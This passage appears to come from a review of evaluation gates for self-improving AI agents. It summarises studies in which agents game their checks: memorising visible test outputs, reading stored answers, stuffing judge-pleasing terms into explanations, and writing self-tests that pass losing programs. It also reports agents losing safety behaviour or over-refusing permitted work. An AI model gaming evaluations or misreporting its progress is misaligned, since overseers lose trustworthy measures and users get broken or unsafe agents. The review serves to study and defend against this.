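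They suggest that the edits were shortcuts for particular tasks, but the edits they describe include plenty of general advice, such as producing a deliverable early and rechecking the task's constraints before finishing. They also raise the possibility that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a harness to improve, because a shell and a short prompt are enough for most tasks the model can solve at all. Selecting a harness on ten tasks is also coarse, since a single task moves the score by 10 points.

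### New topics

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to optimize the prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. Reports are scored from 0 to 1. A wrong answer gets 0, and a right one is scored mainly on whether its links work and its sources are relevant and support the claims. The researchers grouped the questions by source article and assigned whole groups to the training, validation or test set, so no topic appears in two sets. The training and validation sets had 24 questions each, and the test set had 500. They ran the whole optimization three times.

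| Search | Gain on validation questions | Gain on test questions (new topics) | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

The gain on new topics is statistically clear in all three searches, but the validation gain does not reliably predict how large it will be. The first search did better than the third on validation but worse on the test. The average score can also rise while many questions score lower. In the first search, 287 test questions scored higher than before and 147 scored lower, although some of those changes must be noise.

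Nearly half the words in the first search's winning prompts were training questions, answers and source addresses that GEPA had copied under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts". Lumer and colleagues checked whether this copied material raised the score, since it could explain the gap.

The optimised prompts gained 0.090 on the 24 training questions, hardly more than on new topics, and the agent answered no more of the training questions correctly than before. Some of the memorised answers didn't match the dataset's. This check is weak on its own, because a gain measured on 24 questions has a standard error of about 0.065. But on 96 new questions about the training topics, the gain was smaller for topics with memorised answers (0.071) than for the others (0.154).

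They also removed the key and two examples that contained answers, then tested the stripped prompts on 100 test questions. The full prompts gained 0.083 and the stripped prompts gained 0.047. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.021 to +0.096, so the test detected no benefit from the memorised material, though a small one remains possible.

The first search's gain was 0.202 on the validation questions, 0.112 on fresh questions about the training topics, and 0.079 on new topics. Most of the shortfall from the validation gain already appeared on the training topics, which suggests that it came from luck in picking the best of seven candidates on 24 questions with a noisy grader. The further drop of 0.033 on new topics would come from changes that were too specific to the training topics, but it is no larger than its standard error. This split is approximate because the validation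 and training questions cover different topics.

Narrowness may have done little harm here because checking that a source supports a claim is useful on any topic. Lumer and colleagues expect more memorisation, and more reward for it, in fields where the same few products or customers keep coming up, but they haven't tested this.

The kind of feedback also made a difference. When GEPA received one overall score instead of comments on each aspect of the citations, the validation score rose by 0.040, and the gate would have counted this as progress, but the score on new topics fell by 0.021. With only two searches per version, this evidence is suggestive at best.

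### Spending the same compute on more attempts

A loop that tries five versions of an agent on the same tasks also gives the agent five attempts at each task, so some of the apparent gain from a better harness may come from the repeated attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore compared harness evolution with five attempts under the original harness on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and averaged the results over three models.

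| Method | Success rate, task tests available | Success rate, no task tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original harness, one attempt | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Evolved harness, one attempt | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Evolving harness, any of five rounds | 79.0% | not reported |
| Original harness, best of five attempts | 82.0% | 72.3% |

Repeated attempts alone could account for the evolving harness's apparent gain of 11 points. With tests available, it solved 79.0% of tasks at least once, while five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0%. In a single attempt, the selected harness was only about two points better than the original, even on the tasks that had guided the search. Without tests, letting the model choose the best of its own five attempts still worked better than changing the harness.

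A team pays for a search once but pays for extra attempts on every request, so comparing methods at equal compute on a benchmark doesn't show which is cheaper in use. Over 100,000 requests, a harness that is truly two points better may be worth more than a method that costs five times as much to run. The team still needs the comparison to tell whether the harness improved at all.

Editing the harness worked better than repeated attempts in ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover. With a limit of 2,000 actions per game, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could edit its own memory, skills and tools during play. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote small tools, such as one that compares two frames of a game, and used each about ten times. Because each game had its own evolving harness, these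 results don't show whether the edits would help in a game the agent hadn't played.

### What a loop reports when nothing has changed

A team can also test its measurements by running them on an agent that nobody has edited. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this for loops that train a model on its own answers. The researchers evaluated Qwen3-8B twice without this training and treated the second evaluation as if it came from a new version.

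When the unchanged model was rerun on 200 maths problems at temperature zero, with one answer per problem, six answers went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong. A gate would have counted these as six fixes and nine regressions. Sending requests one at a time instead of 64 at once prevented most of these changes, but about 2% of the answers still switched between right and wrong.

Some researchers look for new abilities by counting problems that the old model failed in every attempt and the new one solved at least once. In one comparison between two evaluations of the same unchanged model, with 128 attempts per problem, this method falsely counted 7 of 25 competition problems as gains. Requiring two successes reduced the count to zero, but across 110 such comparisons the stricter rule still had a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. A single comparison is therefore not enough to establish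 a false-alarm rate. Estimates based on four evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and nine were needed to get reliably within two percentage points of the rate from all eleven.

This baseline also makes real damage easier to recognise. On 1,163 problems chosen because the model solved them only some of the time, one self-training method raised average accuracy by 5.6 points. However, it also lost 106 problems that the model had been solving, compared with typically eight for the unchanged model.

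The rates would be different for a loop that edits prompts, but the check works the same way. A team can submit the incumbent as if it were a new candidate and count how often the gate accepts it. If the loop already rescores its incumbent regularly, the team can compare those scores without running more evaluations.

### Running the loop again in a different order

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write notes after each task and consult them in later ones. It used two methods, neither of which tests whether a note improves performance before keeping it, so these loops have no gate in the usual sense. The agents worked through three benchmarks of web tasks, with three runs of each setup.

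In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between runs when the agent kept notes than when it kept none. On 180 tasks involving GitLab, the difference between the best and worst runs rose from 4.4 points without notes to 7.8 points with a note-keeping method called ReasoningBank.

Task order mattered even more. WebArena, one of the benchmarks, lists many of its easier tasks first. ReasoningBank raised the success rate by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points in that order, but lowered it by an average of 4.5 points in two random orders. Real users don't send their easy requests first, so results from the standard order are too favourable.

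Some of the notes show how an early accident can affect later tasks. When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated a distance with a formula for the shortest path across a sphere. This sometimes gave an acceptable answer, so the agent saved the method and used it in later tasks. It used the method more often when it had saved it earlier.

Ye and colleagues then gave the note-writing model the grading rules, error messages from the website and a list of actions to avoid. ReasoningBank's scores in the two random orders rose by 2.9 and 1.1 points but stayed below the score of the agent without notes. Ye and colleagues recommend checking notes before the agent relies on them, but they did not test a gate that does this.

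Testing one finished agent on held-out tasks can't reveal this kind of instability. A team that plans to let a loop run unattended needs to run the loop from the start several times, with the tasks in different orders, and test each resulting agent.

### Designing the suite

How to split a suite depends on what will be new when the agent is in use. If the support agent is about to take on new customers, all of a customer's cases should go into the same split. If it will keep serving the same ten customers, rules about their invoices are useful, and splitting by date makes more sense. The oldest cases can be used to guide the edits, later ones to choose which edits to keep, and the most recent for the final test.

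Only splitting by topic has direct support from these experiments, and that support is modest. Lumer and colleagues found a gain 0.033 higher on familiar topics than on new ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Splitting by customer or date is supported only by reasoning, since none of the experiments tried either. The closest is the Terminal-Bench study that added ten tasks, but it chose them by time limit, not date. Its agents also kept the same model throughout, so a team that plans to change models has to rerun its own comparison. A drawback of grouped splits is that a selection set with three customers provides little evidence about a fourth, even if it contains hundreds of cases.

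Hiding cases from the proposer prevents it from copying their answers, though a change can still be accepted because it scored well on them by luck. The answer key in the deep-research prompts came from training questions that GEPA could read. Neither these experiments nor the runs in which Bertran and colleagues deliberately induced overfitting changed only the proposer's access to the cases, so the effect of access alone is unknown.

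Rotating test cases should prevent lock-in, though Hu and Tang found no higher final gain in the one setting where they tried it. Rotation doesn't broaden a suite if the new cases come from the same customers and topics. Adding recent requests of kinds the suite lacks would broaden it, but both versions of the agent would then have to run on the new cases, because scores from different sets aren't comparable.

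Lumer and colleagues propose retesting a deployed agent on a schedule, using questions about new people and products, and checking its prompts for memorised facts. They argue that an agent whose prompts contain a memorised policy date will keep scoring well on old cases after the policy has changed. They have not tried this schedule.

The argument for keeping a final test set that the team rarely uses is mostly mathematical, but the deep-research study offers a practical example. Without such a set, the study would have reported a gain of 0.202 from its first search instead of 0.079. Hu and Tang recommend publishing the score on this set with its standard error, next to the score used for selection.

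None of these studies tested how often a team can evaluate on the final set. Each time the result changes which version the team releases, the set becomes a little more like a selection set. A sensible rule is to move cases that have influenced a decision into the development data and replace them with cases from customers or topics the loop hasn't used.

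## Audits of evaluator exploitation and lost safety behaviour

A self-improving loop can also raise its score by exploiting the evaluation, without making the agent any better. By contrast, a narrow test suite at least rewards skills that help some users, and random grading errors favour no particular edit. Because the loop keeps whatever scores well, it can find exploits even if nobody asks for them. It can also lose a safety behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, if no test case scores that behaviour. Adding more test cases of the same kind doesn't solve either problem.

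### Gains that disappear in realistic use

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study of agents that optimise code over 100 steps. On 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself, and the researchers measured how fast a full model trained with it. On ten tasks from ALE-Bench, which covers problems such as scheduling and packing, the agents saw scores on a limited set of cases and the researchers used the full set. The researchers called a result "reward hacking" if the score the agents saw improved but the researchers' more realistic measure didn't. This happened in 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench ones.

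The study counts any training speed at or below the original as hacking, which doesn't establish that an agent cheated. A kernel may take up so little of the training time that a genuine speed-up barely changes the total, and measurement noise alone would put about half of these harmless cases in the hacking group. The 73.8% measures how often a visible gain failed to carry over to training speed, whatever the cause.

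Longer searches made the problem worse. The share of KernelBench tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a realistic gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100 steps.

SpecBench has 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. Its visible tests check one feature at a time, and its hidden tests combine the same features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower under each of three search methods. The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although program size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

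In one run on the C compiler task, the search ended with a program that had memorised the expected outputs of the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search had already produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but discarded it because its visible score was lower.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent left work incomplete in ways the visible tests couldn't detect, building features that worked separately but failed in combination. One agent's SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Human supervision didn't prevent a similar gap in a project that didn't use SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under continuous supervision, and the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It mostly failed by accepting invalid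 programs, which were missing from the test suite used to develop it.

### Programs that recognise the test

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) investigated why individual gains failed to carry over. Three models, none of them prompted to game the test, optimised GPU programs for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. Each search kept a new version only if it scored higher on a few configurations, such as particular input sizes. Gallego then ran the final version on a configuration the search had never used.

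In 53 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the tested configurations. In 16 of these (30%), the program gave wrong results on the new configuration or gained less than 5% there.

| Cause of the failure | Programs |
|---|---:|
| Tuned for the tested configurations and neglected others | 9 |
| Gave wrong results on a configuration the search never ran | 2 |
| Used a strategy that suited only the tested data or sizes | 3 |
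| Improved genuinely, but the new configuration left no room for a gain | 2 |

One program in the first group was 8.1 times as fast as the original on the tested configurations but 10% slower on the new one. Excluding the two harmless cases, 14 of the 53 gains (26%) had a real fault. The rate is uncertain because Gallego ran only one search for each model and task. When he repeated three searches, one failure recurred through a different shortcut, so blocking a known shortcut may not be enough.

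The 30% also leaves out four programs that passed the final test because the models had written special code for the configuration reserved for it. Three task descriptions had accidentally included that configuration. When Gallego removed it from the descriptions and repeated the searches, the special code disappeared. For one of the programs, speed on the reserved configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original's.

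### Stored answers and persuasive wording

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running loops that rewrite prompts for contract review, compliance checks and code assessment. In early runs, the agents could read files from previous evaluations, and some found the expected answers there. On a suite of 47 contract cases, an agent scored 100% with this access and 68.1% without it. Across six suites, the runs with stored answers all scored 100%, while runs without them scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

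Another loop exploited its judge, a language model that compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain terms, and the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation contained them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at identifying defects. Restricting file access couldn't have prevented this, because the new prompt broke no rule.

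Wahi is the sole author, the systems are private, and most of the suites have fewer than 20 cases. These observations show that such exploits occur in working systems, but not how common they are. The same is true of the 2025 case in which one Darwin Gödel Machine agent gamed a metric. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to audit released runs of five self-improving systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. The model flagged suspect changes in all five, but these runs have no verified labels to check its findings against.

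### When the agent writes its own tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models write programs to play Atari games and tests for those programs. Each model revised both over ten rounds. At the end, six of the seven Pong programs lost 21–0, slightly worse than random play, yet they scored between 0.83 and 1.00 out of 1 on the models' own tests. The Breakout programs averaged between 0 and 19 points, compared with 30.5 for a human player, and also scored high on the models' own tests.

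A model that misunderstands the game may build the same mistake into both the program and the tests, without intending to weaken the tests. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary software, where a program passed all of its agent-written tests but could at first build little beyond a simple C program. Adding the missing features took about another week.

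Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that sees only the evidence available to the agent:

false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − D

D is the largest difference in the probability of any visible result between good and bad edits. Suppose good edits pass the agent's tests 95% of the time, bad edits pass 90% of the time, and nothing else visible distinguishes them. D is then 0.05, so the two error rates add up to at least 95%, whatever rule the gate applies to these results. For example, accepting every edit that passes would accept 90% of the bad edits and reject 5% of the good ones. To lower the total, the gate needs evidence that differs more between good and bad edits.

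### A lineage that exploited less

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, found that exploitation fell as an agent improved. Over eight days, their loop proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's code and accepted seven. They then tested the starting agent and two of its successors on 38 combinations of a GPU kernel and a model-training task, none of which had influenced the selection. The starting agent produced a visible gain without a realistic one in 55% of combinations. This rate fell to 39% for the version accepted at step 47 and 32% for the final version. It was also 39% for an agent that engineers at the same company had developed over two years.

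In the earlier KernelBench study, longer searches widened the gap, but those searches chose programs by their visible scores. Here, the outer loop chose between research agents by the hidden scores of their programs, so an agent gained nothing by exploiting the visible tests. This plausibly explains the decline, though the researchers didn't run the loop with visible scores for comparison. They also can't tell which rewrites caused the decline. One candidate is a reminder the loop added to the agent's coding prompts that hidden tests will determine the score.

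The evidence comes from one lineage. The drop from 55% to 32% is from 21 combinations to 12, and the 23-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points if the two sets of results are independent. Weco AI produced both this study and SpecBench, and both count harmless failures to generalise as reward hacking. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that self-improvement must increase exploitation.

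### Safety behaviour that no case scores

An edit can make an agent less safe even when the task gain is real. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) found that agents could lose safety behaviour as they accumulated memories, and introduce security vulnerabilities when they created and reused tools. This affected even agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time. An agent can therefore become less safe even if its underlying model stays the same.

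*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how safety changes when models train on tasks they set for themselves, which updates their weights. It used two existing training methods, AZR for the Qwen2.5 models and R-Zero for the Qwen3 models. Attack success is the rate at which harmful requests get through, so lower is better. Resistance is the rate at which a model avoids gaming a reward when its memory encourages it to, so higher is better. The third figure in each cell is for training with a supervisor, a separate language model that reviews the tasks, reasoning and results.

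| Model | Attack success: before, after, with supervisor | Resistance: before, after, with supervisor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 15.6, 24.1, 22.5 | 53.7, 58.5, 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9, 19.7, 19.1 | 56.1, 36.6, 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 18.2, 21.1, 16.2 | 58.5, 53.7, 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 13.7, 15.6, 13.9 | 73.2, 65.9, 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1, 16.0, 10.0 | 56.1, 29.3, 53.7 |
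| Qwen3-8B | 19.2, 12.8, 7.9 | 61.0, 34.1, 73.2 |

Self-training lowered resistance in five of the six models, but attack success rose in three and fell in the other three. Qwen3-8B's coding score rose from 61.2 to 65.5 and its maths score from 39.2 to 44.7, and fewer attacks succeeded. A gate that checked these three measures would have accepted the self-trained model, even though its resistance had fallen by almost half.

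The supervisor writes its criticisms into the prompts for later training steps. It more than restored Qwen3-8B's resistance, but the model scored 0.9 points lower on coding than with ordinary self-training. A fixed prompt based on the supervisor's guidelines reached only 43.9% resistance, so the ongoing feedback seems to have mattered. The resistance percentages all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 41, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The supervisor's gain of 7.3 points on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for example, is three cases. The supervisor tries to improve the training but doesn't decide whether to release the result, so it isn't a gate.

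### How an unsafe version stays in use

Suppose an agent checks a user's permission before every protected action. An edit saves time by having the agent store the result and check again only when the user's access token changes. The edited agent passes every test. Later, the service introduces permissions that someone else can withdraw without changing the token, and the agent keeps acting after they are withdrawn.

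In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure in 72 simulated histories, with three models as editors. Every version in use had passed all the initial tests. After four rounds, the researchers introduced a new permission rule and tests for it. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 were now unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse permitted work instead. Qwen3 Coder's programs remained correct, as did the original programs, which always checked permission.

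The loop then continued for several rounds. Whether the unsafe programs stayed in use depended on which versions it tested under the new rule:

| Versions retested | Unsafe at the end, same suite | Unsafe at the end, independent tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| Only the version chosen for the next edit | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| Only the version in use | 0 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
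| Both | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

In the first two rows, the loop still used old scores to choose which version to run, so the faster, unsafe program kept its high rank.

The same thing happened with search components from OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Old scores kept an unsafe program in use in 22 of 48 histories, although every affected archive also contained a correct one. After the researchers updated the scores and continued the search, all 48 histories ended with a program fully correct on the original suite. Independent tests still found three unsafe programs, compared with 25 when the search used old scores.

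An unsafe version can also remain in use after a gate correctly rejects every candidate. Most acceptance rules keep the incumbent when no candidate passes, even if the incumbent fails the same tests. Zhang and colleagues had two models each attempt to repair 42 unsafe programs, with two proposed repairs per attempt. Both repairs failed in 14 of the 84 attempts. In all 14, keeping the incumbent left an unsafe program running, while returning to the original program restored safety.

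A gate therefore has to retest the incumbent whenever the rules or tools change, and it needs a fallback for when no new version passes. It has to retest the fallback too, because an older version may also fail the new tests. If no version passes, the agent should pause. These precautions didn't cancel the benefit of optimising. In the main experiment, loops that used full validation, or that returned to an earlier version that passed the current tests, ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of validation.

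The experiment was easier than most real cases because a correct original program was always available and the tests for the new rule came with the rule. A team running a live agent would first have to notice that the old tests no longer covered the risk.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

Guo and colleagues tested the most direct remedy for self-written tests, an audit that the agent can't see or change. Their method, SEAL, runs both the candidate and the incumbent on hidden games and rejects the candidate if it does clearly worse. The agent learns only whether the gate accepted its edit. The table gives the average final Breakout score across six models, with three runs per model.

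| Gate | Average final score |
|---|---:|
| None | 9.1 |
| The agent may only make its tests stricter | 7.3 |
| The agent's program must beat a trivial one | 6.1 |
| The agent's own tests decide, with a return to the old version after a rejection | 9.6 (five models) |
| Hidden audit that reports only the decision | 21.5 |
| Hidden audit that also reveals its scores | 15.4 |

The fourth row shows that the gate needs evidence from outside the agent's control as well as the ability to go back to the old version. It is less clear that the audit scores must stay secret. Revealing them lowered the average for five of the six models, but results varied widely between runs. The audit also used a game, which provides a reliable score that many teams lack. A hidden audit of a support agent would still need a grader, which could have the same weaknesses as Wahi's judge.

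Wahi also uses separate models to diagnose failures, draft the edit and review it. None of them can read files, run tests or apply a change. A coordinating agent does those things. An edit that fails a mechanical check can't go ahead, even if the reviewer approves it. These checks limit the size of an edit, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the edited prompt still produces output in the right format.

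In about 50 rounds, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six were edits that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the score when the agent ran, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The log may overstate how much the automatic checks caught, because one entry is an edit that, by Wahi's account, only a human audit caught. That edit deleted a judge's entire rubric. The harness filled in default ratings, the measured error improved from 0.96 to 0.92, and the gate accepted the edit. Wahi didn't run the loop without separate roles, so it is unknown how separating them affected the final agent.

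Asking an agent to check itself for exploitation is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues had agents review their own search history whenever the visible score improved. The rate of visible gains without realistic ones fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

### Deterministic checks and their limits

A deterministic check gives the same answer every time, and wording can't influence it. *Small but Mighty* (2026) evaluates one that generates a test suite from a module's existing code and rejects a revision if it fails any of those tests. In an experiment with 470 revisions to a coding agent's harness, the check rejected 59.9% of those that changed the module's behaviour, while the project's own tests rejected 25.3%. The check wrongly rejected 4.0% of the revisions that preserved behaviour. Each decision took 3.5 seconds and needed no model calls.

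The check still missed two in five changes in behaviour. It would also reject changes that a team wants, because its tests treat the old behaviour as correct. It is therefore better suited to the parts of a harness that restrain the agent, such as permission rules, where a person should approve any change in behaviour anyway.

When a language model has to be the judge, a team can at least check that it responds to the right property. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) recommends removing the property the gate should judge from its input and running the gate again. If the scores don't change, they don't depend on that property. The test took 40 model calls. The paper also found that three request settings its gate relied on didn't work as assumed. In one case, a company gateway dropped the required output format without reporting an error.

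### Hidden tests and planted cases

Hidden tests exposed most of the exploits in these studies. Letting the agent see and learn from such tests is a less certain remedy. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, as the hidden ones do. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. More informative tests help when an agent can do the work but has no signal to guide it, though not much when the work is too hard for it.

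A hidden test also has to measure the same quality as the visible score. In Gallego's experiments, all nine programs that had neglected untested configurations still gave correct results on them, so a hidden test of correctness alone would have passed all nine. The hidden cases should also be hard to guess, because a model may prepare for every value on a short, public list of standard settings without knowing which one the test uses. Gallego's tests worked better when they used unusual sizes or changed the distribution of the data.

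Wahi suggests adding a case that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an audit. He got the idea by accident when agents with stored answers passed a case whose expected answer was plainly wrong. Such a case takes little effort to write and can reveal leaks that nobody has thought of. It wouldn't have caught the agent that pleased the judge, because that agent's score was far from perfect.

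Small hidden sets remain a weakness in practice. On Wahi's largest suite, one optimisation raised the score by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this his best evidence that a gain carried over to hidden cases, but the 10.5-point rise represents only two cases.

### A separate safety bar

A separate safety threshold, like the separate thresholds for risk classes, prevents task gains from offsetting safety losses. It would reject an edit that fixes ten task cases and breaks four safety cases, but greedy acceptance would keep the edit.

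None of these studies directly compares a gate with such a bar to one that adds everything together. The closest evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, whose validation required a program to pass every test of authorised behaviour before it could compete on cost. Programs in their experiments still achieved large savings under this rule. However, their tasks had exact rules for what a program was allowed to do, and no such rules exist for most harmful requests to a chatbot.

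Qwen3-8B became harder to attack but more prone to gaming a reward, which shows why each safety measure needs its own minimum.

The deployment test also has to include legitimate requests, because an agent that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful ones. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding examples of refusals to an agent's experience reduced the loss of safety but made the agent refuse harmless requests too. To avoid rewarding needless refusals, Zhang and colleagues count a program's failure to complete permitted work as an error.

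## Evaluation gates in deployed systems

Few teams publish how their release gates perform. Most public accounts come from companies that sell models, agents or evaluation tools, and they give advice and worked examples but don't report how many of the gates' decisions were good or bad. The most detailed record of a gate in regular use is a case study by a single author.

### Thirty-eight runs of one gate

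Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed a marketing-analytics assistant for four weeks before its launch. The assistant runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash and passes each question through eight specialised agents. Developers made the changes, but the gate would work the same way in an automated loop. Every merge into the main code triggered the test suite, which grew from 59 to 133 cases.

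| Measure | Needed for promotion | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | at least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept across a conversation | at least 90% | 100% |
| Response time, 95th percentile | under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | 96–100% |
| Sources cited where needed | at least 80% | 50–100% |

The gate promotes a build that meets all five thresholds. If any measure falls below 70% of its threshold, such as 56% for citing sources, the gate orders a rollback. Anything in between goes on hold until an engineer has looked at it. (The published pseudocode needs a correction before anyone copies it. It treats every measure as better when higher, so a response time under 10.5 seconds would trigger a rollback.)

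The gate promoted 36 builds, held none and rejected two. Both rejections came in the first two runs, when the assistant cited sources in only half the cases that needed them. Ordinary software tests had not caught this. The two rejections probably reflect a single fault, so the study has roughly one example of the gate catching a fault.

Maiorano also recalculated the decisions with parts of the gate removed, and found that without the citation measure the gate would have promoted both bad builds. That follows from the design, because a build counted as a severe failure only if the full gate had rejected it, and citation was the only measure on which these two builds fell below the threshold. The comparison can't reveal bad builds that passed all five measures.

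Some of the measures could hardly have caught anything. The safety score changed only when the suite changed, so it never distinguished one build from another. The task-success threshold was far below normal performance. After a perfect run on 106 cases, the next build could have failed 21 of them and still passed. A comparison with the previous build would have caught a drop of that size.

The gate also agreed poorly with human evaluators. Two people judged 60 responses without seeing the gate's results, and matched it on 67% and 63% of them. Their Cohen's kappa scores were 0.17 and 0.00, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Maiorano attributes much of the disagreement to faults that a reader can't see, since 16 of the 20 responses that failed the gate failed for being too slow.

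That doesn't explain why the gate passed some bad responses. A judging model rejected 9 of the 40 responses that the gate had passed, for problems such as invented product features and answers that broke off early. If the same share held for the whole suite, true task success would be about 76%, below the threshold for promotion. This estimate is rough because the sample balanced question types and the judge agreed only moderately with one evaluator and only slightly with the other.

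The study shows that a team can run such a gate on every merge and that the gate can stop an obvious fault. Because the system had no users yet, the study can't show how many harmful builds got through.

### OpenAI's loop, step by step

OpenAI's tutorial on self-evolving agents, written with the consulting firm Bain, publishes its code and example output, so a reader can check each decision. OpenAI sells the models and the evaluation platform that the tutorial uses. The tutorial presents its loop as a simplified example and recommends that people approve new prompts in production.

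In the loop, the agent summarises a drug-approval document one section at a time, and four graders score each summary from 0 to 1. The grader for chemical names requires 0.8, and the graders for length, similarity to the source and overall quality each require 0.85. A summary passes if three of the four graders pass it or if the average score reaches 0.85. If it fails, another model receives the prompt, the section, the summary and the graders' feedback, and writes a new prompt. Each section gets up to three attempts.

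The new prompt goes into use before any test. In the published run, the loop worked through five sections and wrote five new prompts:

| Prompt | Section 1 | Section 2 | Section 3 | Section 4 | Section 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| v0 (original) | 0.805, fail | | | | | 0.805 |
| v1 | 0.720, fail | | | | | 0.720 |
| v2 | 0.762, pass | 0.612, fail | | | | 0.687 |
| v3 | | 0.915, pass | 0.684, fail | | | 0.800 |
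| v4 | | | 0.684, fail | | | 0.684 |
| v5 (final) | | | 0.920, pass | 0.737, pass | 0.750, pass | 0.802 |

On the first section, the original prompt, v0, failed, but v2 passed with a lower average because three graders passed it. The run gives no reason to prefer the final prompt, v5, to v0, although OpenAI concludes that the loop worked. The two prompts never ran on the same section, and their averages are almost identical. Running both on other sections of the tutorial's dataset would have given a direct comparison.

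The pass condition is also very lenient. Suppose each grader independently passes 70% of a prompt's summaries. Then 24% of the summaries would pass if all four graders had to approve, but 65% pass when only three must. Even if rewriting the prompt makes no difference, 96% of sections will pass within three attempts. The final prompt, v5, passed on all three of its sections, but this only shows with 95% confidence that its true pass rate is at least 37%. The loop kept v5 because of the first pass, so only the other two are independent evidence, and they lower that bound to 22%.

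A worse problem is that an agent could pass by copying the whole section. The copy would contain every chemical name and match the source perfectly, and the quality grader, which checks for missing facts, would probably pass it. It would then fail only the length grader, and passing the other three is enough. The published run was heading this way, since its final prompt forbids the agent to paraphrase, summarise or omit anything, even though the agent's task is to summarise.

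The tutorial keeps a numbered history of prompts and includes a function that returns to an earlier one, but the loop never calls it. According to the text, the loop ends by restoring the prompt with the highest total score, but the code restores the last one that passed. Both rules lead to v5 here, though a total favours whichever prompt ran on the most sections. If no prompt passes on any section, the code keeps the latest rewrite, which has never been run. It would be safer to return to the original prompt.

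Missing results can also produce a pass. The code checks for the graders' results ten times and then uses whatever has arrived, so if only one grader has returned a result and that result is a pass, the summary's pass share is 100%. In another published log, an attempt used all its checks and then passed, though the log doesn't show how many graders had returned results. A gate should treat a missing result as a failure.

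The tutorial also uses GEPA and describes it as training on one dataset and validating on another. In the code, the validation cases are the first tenth of the training data and are also used for training. The log shows three validation cases, on which the best average rose from 0.218 to 0.235. This is too little evidence to support the tutorial's claim that GEPA's prompt generalises better.

### What Amazon, Google and Anthropic recommend

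Amazon Web Services (AWS) opposes letting an agent change itself while it is serving users. Its guidance, *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, warns that feedback from live use is noisy and that a bad automatic update can affect every running copy of the agent. It therefore recommends testing changes offline, with an evaluation service that AWS sells, and releasing them gradually. It also recommends monitoring the system that collects feedback, because the agent stops improving if that system fails unnoticed. When scores decline, AWS recommends testing several new prompts and deploying the one that scores best, but the winning score will tend to exaggerate the gain.

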